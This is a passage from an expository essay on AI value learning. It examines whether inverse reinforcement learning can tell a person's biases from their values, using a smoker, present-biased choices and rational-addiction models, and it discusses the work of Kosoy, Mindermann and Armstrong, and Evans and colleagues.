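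Her main evidence is that people act differently once they learn about an error, but she makes an exception for errors too minor to be worth the effort of changing. She also suspects that much of the behavioural economics research showing people acting irrationally doesn't replicate. She cites no data for either claim.

She also argues that it only makes sense to call an AI aligned, good or safe if people have reasonably well-defined values, so anyone choosing how to design an AI has already assumed that they do. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astrophysics even though it isn't perfectly well defined, because it's unclear which particles belong to the sun. She starts with the simplest model, in which a person is a single agent with one utility function, and would move on only when researchers understand that model well and it is clearly inadequate.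 She accepts that the model might need to be extended for preferences that change over time.

I think this is a good reason to expect that there are human values to find, but a learner can't use it to work out which of people's actions express those values.

 

Kosoy's argument handles false beliefs well, since the man who walks to the distant shop will stop once he hears that the nearer one is open. In principle, ADAM can count this in his favor, because a policy covers what he would do after every possible history, including those in which somebody corrects him, but a learner observes only the histories that happened. Kosoy raises this problem and hopes that an AI could identify the program a person's mind is running and work out the rest of the policy from that, though she says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans.

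Other errors persist after people understand them but no longer affect what people do. In a familiar optical illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, even after you have measured them. But a carpenter who knows about the illusion will trust the ruler and cut the board to the right length. A value learner observes behaviour, so this kind of error does little harm.

The smoker fits only in part. He knows smoking is bad for him, and this affects his behaviour, since he makes the healthy choice 9 times out of 10 when planning ahead. But he still smokes 7 times out of 10 when tempted, and there is little reason to think telling him again would change that. The damage to his health is too great for Kosoy's exception for minor errors to apply.

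Her three sources of irrationality don't easily explain his error either. He doesn't lack information, and he has had ten years to think about it. The error hasn't shrunk with experience, and it isn't random, since cravings push him only one way.

The remaining possibility is that cravings aren't part of the smoker's cognitive algorithm. In that case, he wants to be healthy and nicotine is interfering, which is probably how he would describe it himself. But ADAM scores his whole policy, including what he does during cravings. To leave those choices out, the learner would need to know which of his choices come from interference rather than the algorithm, and the formula doesn't provide a way to tell.

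Kosoy speculates that a later version of ADAM might treat part of a person's inner mental life as behaviour too. The evenings the smoker spends working out how to quit would then count as evidence about his goals. Suppose this adds 10 more choices to the original 20, all in favour of health. With the coin-flip scoring, "wants health" rises from 2.0 bits to 7.0, and "wants smoking" falls to practically nothing. But the mixed goal rises from 7.4 bits to 15.0, because it also predicts that he will plan for health whenever he isn't tempted. Its lead over "wants health" grows from 5.4 bits to 8.1.

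## Can behaviour alone separate a person's biases from their values?

Kosoy's formula can't separate the choices that express the smoker's goals from those that come from his cravings. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argue that no method can do this from behaviour without further assumptions about the person.

They divide a person into a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns his wants into actions, including his reasoning, habits and biases. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π:

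p(R) = π

The learner observes the person's policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are, where knowing the product more precisely wouldn't help. To give the learner the best possible chance, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

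### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose the smoker's policy covers only two situations. When he has a craving, he buys cigarettes, and on calm evenings he books an appointment at the quit-smoking clinic. Every row of this table predicts exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to cravings, otherwise does what serves his goals best | Values good health | Help him quit |
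| Gives in to cravings, otherwise does what serves his goals worst | Values bad health | Keep him smoking and cancel the clinic |
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Bring him cigarettes during cravings and book the clinic in between |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep him away from both cigarettes and the clinic |
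| Does what he does whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

The second row fits the behaviour because its two minus signs cancel. Someone who wants bad health and picks the worst way to get it behaves exactly like someone who wants good health and picks the best way. Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three rows degenerate because they fit the behaviour perfectly, but nobody would accept them as a description of the man.

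The last planner ignores the reward function, so it produces the smoker's policy whatever reward function you pair it with. His behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after earlier results about optimisation, and compare it to David Hume's point that you can't work out what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

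Researchers already knew of two other reasons why IRL can't always find a unique reward function. One is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order. The other arises when the learner has watched a perfect planner in too few situations, and watching it in more solves the problem. But if the planner is imperfect in some unknown way, watching it in more situations doesn't necessarily help.

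Choosing a cautious plan doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, using regret, which is how much lower a policy scores than the best possible one. Suppose a reward function scores an assistant's plans from 0 to 100, and the assistant picks a plan that scores 40. If that reward function is right, the assistant has lost 60 points. If the opposite reward function is right, the best plan was the one that scored 0, so the assistant has lost 40. Whatever plan it picks, one of the two losses is at least 50, half the largest possible loss.

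### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but you expect 10 to come next because "add 2" is the simplest. A preference for simple explanations gets around most No Free Lunch theorems in the same way, so it is natural to hope that the learner could choose the planner and reward function with the shortest description.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is 10,000 bits long (a made-up number). Any pair that explains his behaviour gives you his policy when you apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The three degenerate pairs are hardly any longer. For the last row of the table, the program writes out the policy and adds an instruction to ignore the rewards. The programs for the other two write out the policy and add a short loop that picks the highest or lowest number.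 So all three are among the shortest explanations. The pair in the second row is about as long as the correct pair, because it is the correct pair with two minus signs added.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives three of the simplest explanations of human behaviour: we are always fully rational, we are always fully anti-rational, or we have no preferences. The first would mean that every decision of our lives was the best one we could have made, as Armstrong pointed out in a short talk.

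Some of the obvious repairs fail too. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it takes no longer than the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude a reward of 0 for everything, and requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude one that always picks the action with the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a new one that ignores the rewards in half of all situations and rewards whatever the person does in the other half.

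The theorem depends on the programming language. If a language uses the single character "0" to stand for the correct pair, the correct pair is the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann are less sure that the correct pair of planner and reward function takes longer to describe than the degenerate pairs, and they call this a conjecture. One of their arguments is that the correct pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to explain how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long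 looked for a simple way to separate rationality from preferences without finding one.

These arguments show that the correct pair of planner and goals is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, and the conjecture is about which has the longer description. The pair can contain more information than the policy without taking longer to describe. For example, a program that draws a circle from its centre and radius is much shorter than a list of a million points on the circle, even though the program also states the centre. If people's brains really contain something like goals and something like a planner, the correct pair could be the shortest description of what they do.

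In that case, the simplest explanation would be only a few bits shorter than the alternatives. Even a 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, so simplicity might be enough to choose between them. But a difference that small could disappear in a different programming language, and the rejected explanation might be the one that would lead an assistant to help the smoker quit.

### Kosoy's reply

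*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's argument but takes the opposite view, that behaviour can be enough to separate biases from values. Kosoy's reply concerns a contrived utility function that rewards a person for doing exactly what they do.

The simpler version of ADAM scores a goal by taking the length of the shortest policy that pursues it as well as the person does, then subtracting the length of the goal. A program that calculates the contrived function has to contain everything the smoker would do, so it is about as long as his policy, which is 10,000 bits. The shortest policy that does as well is no longer than his, so the contrived function scores roughly 0 or less. A real goal that takes 2,000 bits to describe would score 7,000 if the shortest policy that pursued it as well as he does were 9,000 bits long.

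The other degenerate explanations fail for the same reason. If the reward is always 0, every policy does equally well, including one only a few bits long, so the score is again about 0. If the reward is the opposite of the real goal, the smoker does so badly by it that a tiny program that does nothing would probably do better, and the score is about −2,000.

Mindermann and Armstrong add up the lengths of the planner and the reward function, so anything removed from one must be added to the other. Kosoy gets a different answer because she counts only the length of the goal, then gives credit for how hard it would be to achieve that goal as well as the person does.

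But the theorem still holds, because Kosoy's formula assumes that people are unusually good at getting what they want. Someone who was unusually good at getting the opposite of what they want would behave in exactly the same way, and the formula would infer the opposite of their real goal. Hardly anyone believes that people are like that, so the assumption seems reasonable, but it can't be inferred from behaviour. The disagreement is partly about whether a method that uses it still counts as relying on behaviour alone.

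The reply doesn't help with the mixed goal of smoking when tempted and planning for health otherwise, which is short to describe but includes a real bias. Suppose "values health" takes 2,000 bits to describe, and the exception for cravings takes another 50. The smoker harms his health so often that a cruder policy of 5,000 bits would serve it equally well, but no policy shorter than 9,000 bits does as well as his on the mixed goal. Subtracting the length of each goal gives "values health" a score of 3,000 and the mixed goal a score of 6,950. Kosoy's penalty works against a function that copies the whole policy, but a one-sentence exception adds very little to it, and the more systematic an error is, the easier it is to describe that briefly.

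A footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes another problem for a learner that must infer beliefs as well as goals. Sometimes both can change together without changing any decision. For example, a woman who carries an umbrella may think the chance of rain is 50% and rate getting wet at −10, or think it is 10% and rate getting wet at −50. In both cases the umbrella saves her an expected 5 points. Kosoy suggests inferring only the product of probability and utility.

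### Learning the planner from data

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes two ways to proceed despite the impossibility result. You can assume a particular model of people's mistakes and hope it is close enough, or you can learn a model of their mistakes at the same time as their utility function.

Shah and colleagues tried the second in 2019. They used a differentiable planner, a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning, whose way of planning can change with training. They tested it on simulated people who moved around small grids and had biases such as present bias and overconfidence. Because the people were simulated, the researchers could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

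A learner can't infer both a person's biases and their rewards from behaviour without an extra assumption, and one study tried two. The first is that the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce people's behaviour on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and looks for the rewards that explain their behaviour on other tasks. The second is that people are close to optimal, in which case the learner needs no known rewards. The network starts as a nearly rational planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

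Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the harm from replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between relying purely on data and relying on known human biases.

Neither assumption fits the smoker well. If you paid him to play a game, you would know what he was trying to achieve, but he wouldn't crave the points as he craves nicotine, so his play wouldn't reveal the bias that matters. The second assumption is false for someone who gives in on 90 days out of 100. A learner that starts by treating him as nearly rational could fit his record by adjusting either the planner or the reward, and it might well adjust the reward.

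Later researchers have mostly assumed a source of error in advance, such as limited attention or imperfect memory, and used data to estimate the details. Varying β between comparisons in chatbot training also requires an outside judgement about which comparisons to distrust.

### Other ways to break the tie

Watching someone make choices in many different settings helps separate their biases from their values only when the learner has also ruled out most planners. Otherwise, the No Free Lunch theorem applies even if the learner knows what the person would do in every setting.

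Evans and colleagues' learner could infer what simulated diners wanted because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it considered only six planners. One was rational apart from noise, one was tempted by nearby donuts without expecting to be, and one was tempted and planned around it. Each came in two versions, one that knew which restaurants were open and one that might not. None was anti-rational, so a detour around the Donut Store could reveal what the diner wanted. Some results were still ambiguous. For example, the same behaviour could come from a diner that chose very noisily or one that didn't foresee its own temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that pointing out the limited list of planners isn't a criticism, since inferring preferences always requires some assumptions.

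People separate biases from values every day. If a friend lights a cigarette an hour after swearing off them, you don't conclude that he was lying about wanting to quit, and most people who know him would agree. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that, because the theorem applies to people too, we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that "everyone is rational" is a simpler theory than the machinery of human empathy, so an AI without that machinery could predict us perfectly and still conclude that we are fully rational.

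Armstrong hopes to give AI systems these shared assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a learner needs only a few of them, and people can supply them by labelling some examples as biases, such as a case of the social security number effect. This seems promising for the smoker, because he and most of his friends would label his smoking a mistake.

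Training a value learner on people's judgments of which behaviour is biased would work less well where people disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. The order of the questions can also affect how people describe their own values. What a learner inferred from such labels would depend partly on who did the labelling and how the questions were asked.

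Looking inside the person could also help, because goals that are opposites in a given situation can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens.

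If Alice were a computer program, you could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. You would still have to know that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and a human brain has no such labels. For a human Alice, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though they add that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behaviour.

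A brain scan of the smoker might show one pattern of activity when he reaches for a cigarette and another when he books a clinic appointment. That would be good evidence that two different processes produce his choices, but somebody would still have to decide whether the first pattern is a craving that interferes with what he wants or is what wanting a cigarette looks like in the brain.

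## Does a present-biased person look as if they do not care about the future?

A value learner can't work out a person's biases from behaviour alone, so it needs some idea of them in advance. Present bias is a good one to build in because psychologists and economists have already written formulas for it.

Most planning models discount the future at a constant rate. A reward t days away gets a weight of γ^t, where γ is the daily discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today, and a reward in ten days counts for 35%. Each extra day of waiting reduces the weight by the same proportion, whether that day is tomorrow or a year from now.

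Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steep the discounting is. If k is 1, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first reduces the remaining value by only about 3%. Evans and colleagues describe someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, this person switches to the $100. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind that never causes such a switch.

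Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

weight today = 1

weight t days from now = b × δ^t

Here b is the present-bias factor, a one-time reduction in the value of everything that isn't immediate, and δ is the long-run factor, which works like γ. If b is 1, the formula reduces to constant discounting.

### Six today or ten tomorrow

Suppose Nora has b = 0.5 and δ = 1. She halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, but doesn't care whether it comes in a day or a year. If you offer her 6 points today or 10 tomorrow, the 10 is worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 6. If you offer her 6 points in seven days or 10 in eight, they are worth 3 and 5, so she chooses the 10.

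Suppose a learner assumes a constant discount rate and sees only her choices between today and tomorrow. It infers that 6 is worth more to her than 10γ, so her daily discount factor γ must be below 0.6. That gives anything ten days away a weight of less than 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, when the true weight is 50%. An assistant that relied on this estimate would take 7 points for her today over 1,000 points in ten days.

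To this learner, at least, a present-biased person does look as if she doesn't care about the future. Also seeing choices she makes a week ahead may not correct this. Suppose the learner sees ten near choices, in which she takes the 6, and ten far choices, in which she takes the 10. No constant discount factor explains both, so a Boltzmann learner has to treat some of her choices as noise. If it knows that the rewards are worth 6 and 10, and assumes β = 1, the discount factor that fits best is 0, which means it infers that she doesn't care about tomorrow at all.

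This happens because heavy discounting makes far choices look unimportant. If Nora's discount factor were 0, neither far reward would matter to her and she would choose between them at random. The chance of ten random choices all matching hers is about 1 in 1,000, which is unlikely but believable. If she were perfectly patient, she would have made a 4-point mistake ten times in a row, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁷. The learner would need almost six far choices for every near one before patience explained her choices better.

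An agency-based learner doesn't have this asymmetry. Under the coin-flip scoring used for the smoker, the goal "get the most points" fits the ten far choices and the goal "get points as soon as possible" fits the ten near ones. A random policy would match either goal on at least 10 of the 20 choices about 59% of the time, so both goals score 0.8 bits. With one more near choice, the impatient goal would score higher. As with the smoker, a mixed goal beats both. "Take whatever is available today, otherwise take the larger reward" fits all 20 choices, scores 20 bits, and takes only a few more words to describe.

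### Does she know?

How a present-biased person behaves also depends on whether they expect to be tempted. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. The reward is −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can go home at any stage for a reward of 0.

Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so now going home is better. There are three ways to respond to this:

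| Type | What they do | What a learner that assumes a constant discount rate could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | Buys a membership and exercises | Values fitness |
| Naive: expects to stick to the plan, then doesn't | Buys a membership and goes home | Enjoys owning a gym membership |
| Sophisticated: foresees giving in | Goes home without buying | Doesn't value fitness |

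All three people have the same reward function and the same discounting. The sophisticated person's behaviour is especially misleading, because someone with no interest in fitness would do the same thing.

Evans and colleagues built both the naive and the sophisticated type into their learner. In their model, each restaurant gives the diner an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later. A doughnut's utility is mostly immediate and a vegetarian meal's is mostly delayed, so a hungry diner standing next to a Donut Store finds the doughnut disproportionately attractive.

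Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival, and a meal at the Vegetarian Cafe is worth 4 on arrival and 14 a step later. The diner starts three steps from the Donut Store and five from the cafe. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the cafe is worth 4/6 + 14/7, or about 2.7, so the diner heads for the cafe. Two steps later, the doughnut is one step away and worth 5, while the cafe is worth only 3.8. The naive diner goes in and eats a doughnut. The sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route that doesn't pass the store.

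The naive diner's path implies that the delayed benefit of the cafe is between about 13 and 20. If it were lower, the diner would never have set out for the cafe, and if it were higher, the diner would have walked past the doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues ran their learner on a path like this, it inferred that the diner either was very noisy or was naive and valued the cafe only somewhat more than the doughnuts.

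### Inferring everything at once

The learner compares whole combinations of utilities, beliefs, type of planner, steepness of discounting and amount of noise, all equally likely at first, so one part of the explanation can constrain another. For example, a diner who takes the long way round to the cafe must like it enough to want to get there, but not so much that they could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in. The path is therefore most probable when the cafe's appeal and the steepness of discounting are in balance.

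The same detour can also happen without temptation. In one version, a Noodle Shop on the way is closed, and a diner who didn't know this may have wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these paths in their own words, without telling them what the diner liked or knew. Thirty-one people explained the path that ended in doughnuts and 40 explained the detour. Their explanations, such as that the diner "did not know there was a closer location", mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation lower, because it accounts for a path only within a narrow range of utilities. The learner's top three explanations for each path matched people's.

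A single path is therefore weak evidence of present bias, which is why the diner's three trips mattered. The learner's probability that the diner preferred the cafe was 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, and it rose further when Evans and colleagues had the learner assume from the start that very noisy behaviour was less likely. The learner that treated the detour as noise also made vaguer predictions of the diner's next trip.

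It is somewhat reassuring that 54% of the 50 human judges agreed with the learner. This shows that it reasons roughly as people do about a simple story, but nobody knows whether people are right. The problem is also small, with only a handful of restaurants, and the learner could check every combination of its settings. Evans and colleagues describe the work as a first step and list more realistic problems as a priority, along with a standard other than human judgement.

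### Gyms, essays and tedious work

Gym members seem to behave much like the naive type. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Members on a monthly contract of over $70, without an employer's subsidy, paid about $17 per visit during their first six months. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit, and 80% of them would have saved money by using one. Over their whole membership, they lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 paid.

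A learner that saw only the contracts would conclude that these people loved the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier make this point about economists, who often infer preferences from contract choices. Economists who assumed that members predict their own attendance correctly would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week, but they went about once a week. A learner that saw only the attendance might make the opposite mistake and conclude that members don't much care about exercise.

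Present bias with sophistication, meaning that people know they will be tempted to skip, could explain the expensive contract, because a monthly fee makes each visit free and so removes one reason to stay at home. But it doesn't explain what members expect. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's survey at a shopping mall, gym members predicted 9.5 visits in the next month, while members in the club records made about 4.2. The survey had only 48 respondents, not all of them gym members, and the forecasts and attendance come from different groups. Still, members who foresaw their own temptation wouldn't expect to go more than twice as often as similar people do.

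Members were also slow to cancel, typically letting more than two full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation of their findings, but people could be overconfident about their self-control or about how efficiently they will get through future chores. They add that pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. So a learner that inferred naive present bias from the gym data could be mistaking the effect of sales pressure for it.

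Students who set their own deadlines look more like the sophisticated type. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) describes a study of professionals on a course at MIT who had to write three short papers. They could choose their own deadlines, but would lose 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. The deadlines were a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. Someone without self-control problems would sensibly have chosen the last day of the course for all three papers, since they could always hand them in early. Only 27% did this. On average, the students set deadlines about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

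A wish to spread out their work doesn't seem to explain why students set early deadlines. In a pilot study with only one paper to write, students still set the deadline an average of about 42 days before the end.

Ariely and Wertenbroch also found that deadlines improved performance. In their second experiment, 60 students looked for errors in three dull texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, then those with a single deadline at the end. But *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that deadlines made a negligible difference. According to the 2024 preprint, 51 of the replication's 120 participants never handed in even the first text, whereas everyone in the original data finished all three.

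But people in the replication still wanted deadlines. Of the 40 who were free to set them, 37 did so for the first two texts, although a late text cost them $2 a day. For a value learner, a person's demand for a commitment device can be evidence of what they want without being evidence that the device works. An assistant that responded to the demand by setting deadlines for everything might not get more work out of them.

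Evidence of present bias is weaker in choices about money. Several studies had failed to find the usual pattern, and Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) suspected in *Working over Time* that using money was the reason. Somebody who takes $100 today doesn't have to spend it today, so taking it early may have nothing to do with temptation. The researchers had people choose when to do real work, and ran a companion study with money. Choices about money were nearly consistent over time, and choices about work were considerably less so. A learner trained only on financial decisions could therefore conclude that a person has almost no present bias, even if that person often puts off chores.

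Present bias also varies with the details of the choice. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, sometimes two days in advance and sometimes when the work was imminent. Their present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain as well as immediate. So a learner can't safely assume that a value of b measured in one setting holds in every other.

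The economist Matthew Gibson reports experiments on effort that refute present bias as the only cause of inconsistent choices. The alternative is optimism, a mistaken belief that the work will be easier to fit in later. Reminding people what they chose before helps distinguish the two, because a reminder can correct a belief but doesn't reduce the desire for leisure today. People's responses were consistent with optimism, which could explain why few of them take up commitment devices when offered, since they don't expect to need them.

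### Which choices would settle it?

Nora's choices between today and tomorrow reveal only the product of b and δ, however many you observe. Suppose she takes 6 points today until you raise tomorrow's reward to 12. Then b × δ is 0.5, but she could have b = 0.5 and δ = 1, or b = 1 and δ = 0.5. In the first case, a reward ten days away has a weight of 0.5, and in the second, about 0.001.

Choices at several delays can, and so can an offer to lock in a choice:

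| | 6 today or 10 tomorrow | 6 in seven days or 10 in eight | Pay a small fee now to lock in the 10 in eight days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (b = 1, δ = 1) | 10 | 10 | No |
| Impatient (b = 1, δ = 0.5) | 6 | 6 | No |
| Present-biased and naive (b = 0.5, δ = 1) | 6 | 10 | No |
| Present-biased and sophisticated (b = 0.5, δ = 1) | 6 | 10 | Yes |

The middle column separates impatience from present bias, and the last column separates naive people from sophisticated ones. If Nora is sophisticated, she knows that in a week she will take the 6. Today that is worth 3 to her and the locked-in 10 is worth 5, so she would give up to 2 points for the lock. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 10 and sees no reason to give up anything for the lock. A consistent person, patient or not, has no use for the lock either.

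Skalse and Abate prove a limit on what a learner can infer from such data. Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how a person discounts, in nearly all environments the learner can't work out the best plan for someone with the same rewards who discounts at a constant rate. An assistant would need to do this to help Nora be as patient as she plans to be. The exception is when the two ways of discounting give the same weight to the next step. Nora gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and a patient planner gives it 1, so this exception doesn't apply to her.

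The theorem is consistent with the table because it allows a reward for any action, including the act of choosing. A learner could explain Nora's far choices by supposing that she enjoys saying she will wait. If we assume that only the points matter to her, that explanation is ruled out and the table holds. Evans and colleagues made a similar assumption when they assigned utilities to restaurants. The assumption is sensible, though some people probably do enjoy making virtuous plans. Skalse and Abate prove the theorem only for tasks that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps, and they leave open which type of planner best describes people.

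### Could her selves act as one?

Nora may not need a special model. Kosoy accepts that changing preferences might force her to extend her framework, but she suggests in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that it may handle hyperbolic discounting without an extension, because superrationality may make a person's successive selves "behave effectively as a single agent". Superrationality is the idea that agents who know they reason alike should each choose as if choosing for all of them.

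We can test this with Nora's offers. Suppose that every day for N days she chooses between 6 points that day and 10 the next. From today's point of view, taking the 6 every day is worth 6 + 3(N − 1), and always waiting is worth 5N. Over two days that is 9 against 10, and the gap grows by 2 points with each extra day. If today's self had to make one choice for all her selves, she would wait. But she does better if she takes the 6 today and her later selves wait, which is worth 11 points over two days. Each self is therefore tempted to leave the waiting to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

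If Nora's selves cooperate, she behaves like a patient person, and even a learner with no model of present bias will interpret her behaviour correctly. Some people may manage this through personal rules, such as never having dessert on a weekday. But Nora took the 6 all ten times, so her selves don't cooperate, and the gym members' selves don't seem to either. If cooperation came easily, nobody would want a commitment device. The diner who takes the long way round to the cafe doesn't trust their later self to walk past the doughnuts, and a student who accepts a penalty for lateness doesn't trust next month's self to keep a promise.

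Kosoy offers the idea as a possibility and doesn't try to prove it. Present bias looks like a case where her single-agent model fails for many people, though perhaps not all.

### Verdict on the three treatments

A noise-based learner gets present bias wrong. From near choices alone, it infers that Nora hardly cares about next week. When an equal number of far choices is added, it infers that she doesn't care about tomorrow. It could do better if most of its data were choices people made well in advance, but most records of behaviour, such as purchases and clicks, show choices made on the spot. In the worst case, even a learner with a nearly correct estimate of the discount rate could infer badly wrong rewards.

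An agency-based learner does somewhat better, since it treats near and far choices as equally informative. But its conclusion depends on how many of each the record contains, and a mixed goal that includes the bias scores higher than both candidates. It should do best with sophisticated people, because a detour or a self-imposed penalty takes some skill to arrange and few random policies would produce one. It has little evidence to use for naive people, who only make plans and abandon them.

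An explicit-bias learner can tell present bias from not caring about the future if it observes choices at several delays or responses to offers of commitment, and if its list of types includes both naive and sophisticated people. It would infer that Nora values the 10 more but is prone to grabbing the 6, so an assistant could offer her the lock instead of the 6. The evidence for this comes mostly from small grids and simulated diners. Outside those settings, a learner whose only named bias was present bias would also attribute the effects of optimism and sales pressure to it. The learner would then try to protect people from temptation when they needed a reminder of how long the work took last time.

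## Would a learner conclude that an addict wants the addiction?

Nora, who takes 6 points today over 10 tomorrow, gets the same offer the next day whatever she chose. But each cigarette a smoker has affects how much he will want the next one, so his preferences seem to change while the learner is measuring them.

Economists describe this with two properties. Reinforcement means that the more someone has used, the more they want to use. Tolerance means that the more they have used, the less they benefit from the same amount. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a month of smoking is worth 1 point to a new smoker and a month without it is worth 0. Once he is addicted, a month of smoking is worth −2 and a month of withdrawal is worth −6. He gets less out of smoking than he used to, but the gap between smoking and not smoking has grown from 1 point to 4. A Boltzmann learner that looks at one month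 at a time and ignores his history would conclude that he likes cigarettes four times as much as he did at the start.

### The addict as a careful planner

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that the preferences don't move at all. A person has one fixed utility function, and it includes a stock of past use, which they call consumption capital. A later version of the model updates the stock like this:

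stock next month = (1 − d) × (stock this month + smoking this month)

The share of the stock that fades each month is d. If d is 0.6, a man who smokes 30 packs a month ends up with a steady stock of 20. If he stops, the stock falls to 8 after a month, then to 3.2, then to 1.3. A bigger stock makes the next cigarette more valuable and his life worse overall.

By "rational", Becker and Murphy mean that people follow a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. The addict knows that today's cigarette will harm him later and smokes it because he thinks the pleasure outweighs the harm. They apply the same theory to jogging, religion and music. The theory also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly, because smoking less now weakens the desire to smoke later, which makes it easier to cut down further. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply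 that people often become addicted because something like a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" if somebody stopped them from using.

A learner that adopts this theory has to interpret a lifetime of smoking as the result of a rational plan. Suppose our smoker carries on for 40 years, or 480 months, and that a single month of withdrawal would have freed him. With the numbers above, he would have lost 6 points by quitting, and he lost 960 by smoking. No sensible planner would choose that, so the learner must reject the numbers. It could infer that he loses at most about 0.01 points per month of smoking, that he would lose at least 960 in withdrawal, or that he discounts the future by more than a third every month, so that next year hardly counts. Becker and Murphy allow for this last possibility, since their concept of rationality doesn't rule out ignoring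 the future. On any of these readings, a helpful assistant would keep supplying him with cigarettes.

### The same cigarettes with present bias

Present bias explains the 40 years of smoking with the same numbers. Suppose the smoker halves the value of everything that isn't immediate but is otherwise perfectly patient. Quitting now is worth −6 to him. Smoking for one more month and then quitting is worth −2 − 3 = −5, so he puts it off. Next month he makes the same comparison and puts it off again. If he always expects to follow through, he can smoke for 480 months while planning each month to quit the next.

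Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, worked this out by adding quasi-hyperbolic discounting to Becker and Murphy's model. They also tested whether smokers look ahead. Earlier researchers had found that people smoked less when prices were going to rise the following year, and took this as support for rational addiction. But of the 160 tax changes that American states made between 1973 and 1996, only 8 became law at least a year before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have known about most of them a year ahead.

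Gruber and Köszegi instead studied the period between a state passing a cigarette tax increase and the increase taking effect. Birth certificates in most states recorded how much the mother smoked, which gave them about 4 million observations a year. Mothers smoked less during this period, before the tax went up. Cigarette sales rose, as you would expect if people were stocking up. New mothers aren't typical smokers, but this is decent evidence that addicts think about the future.

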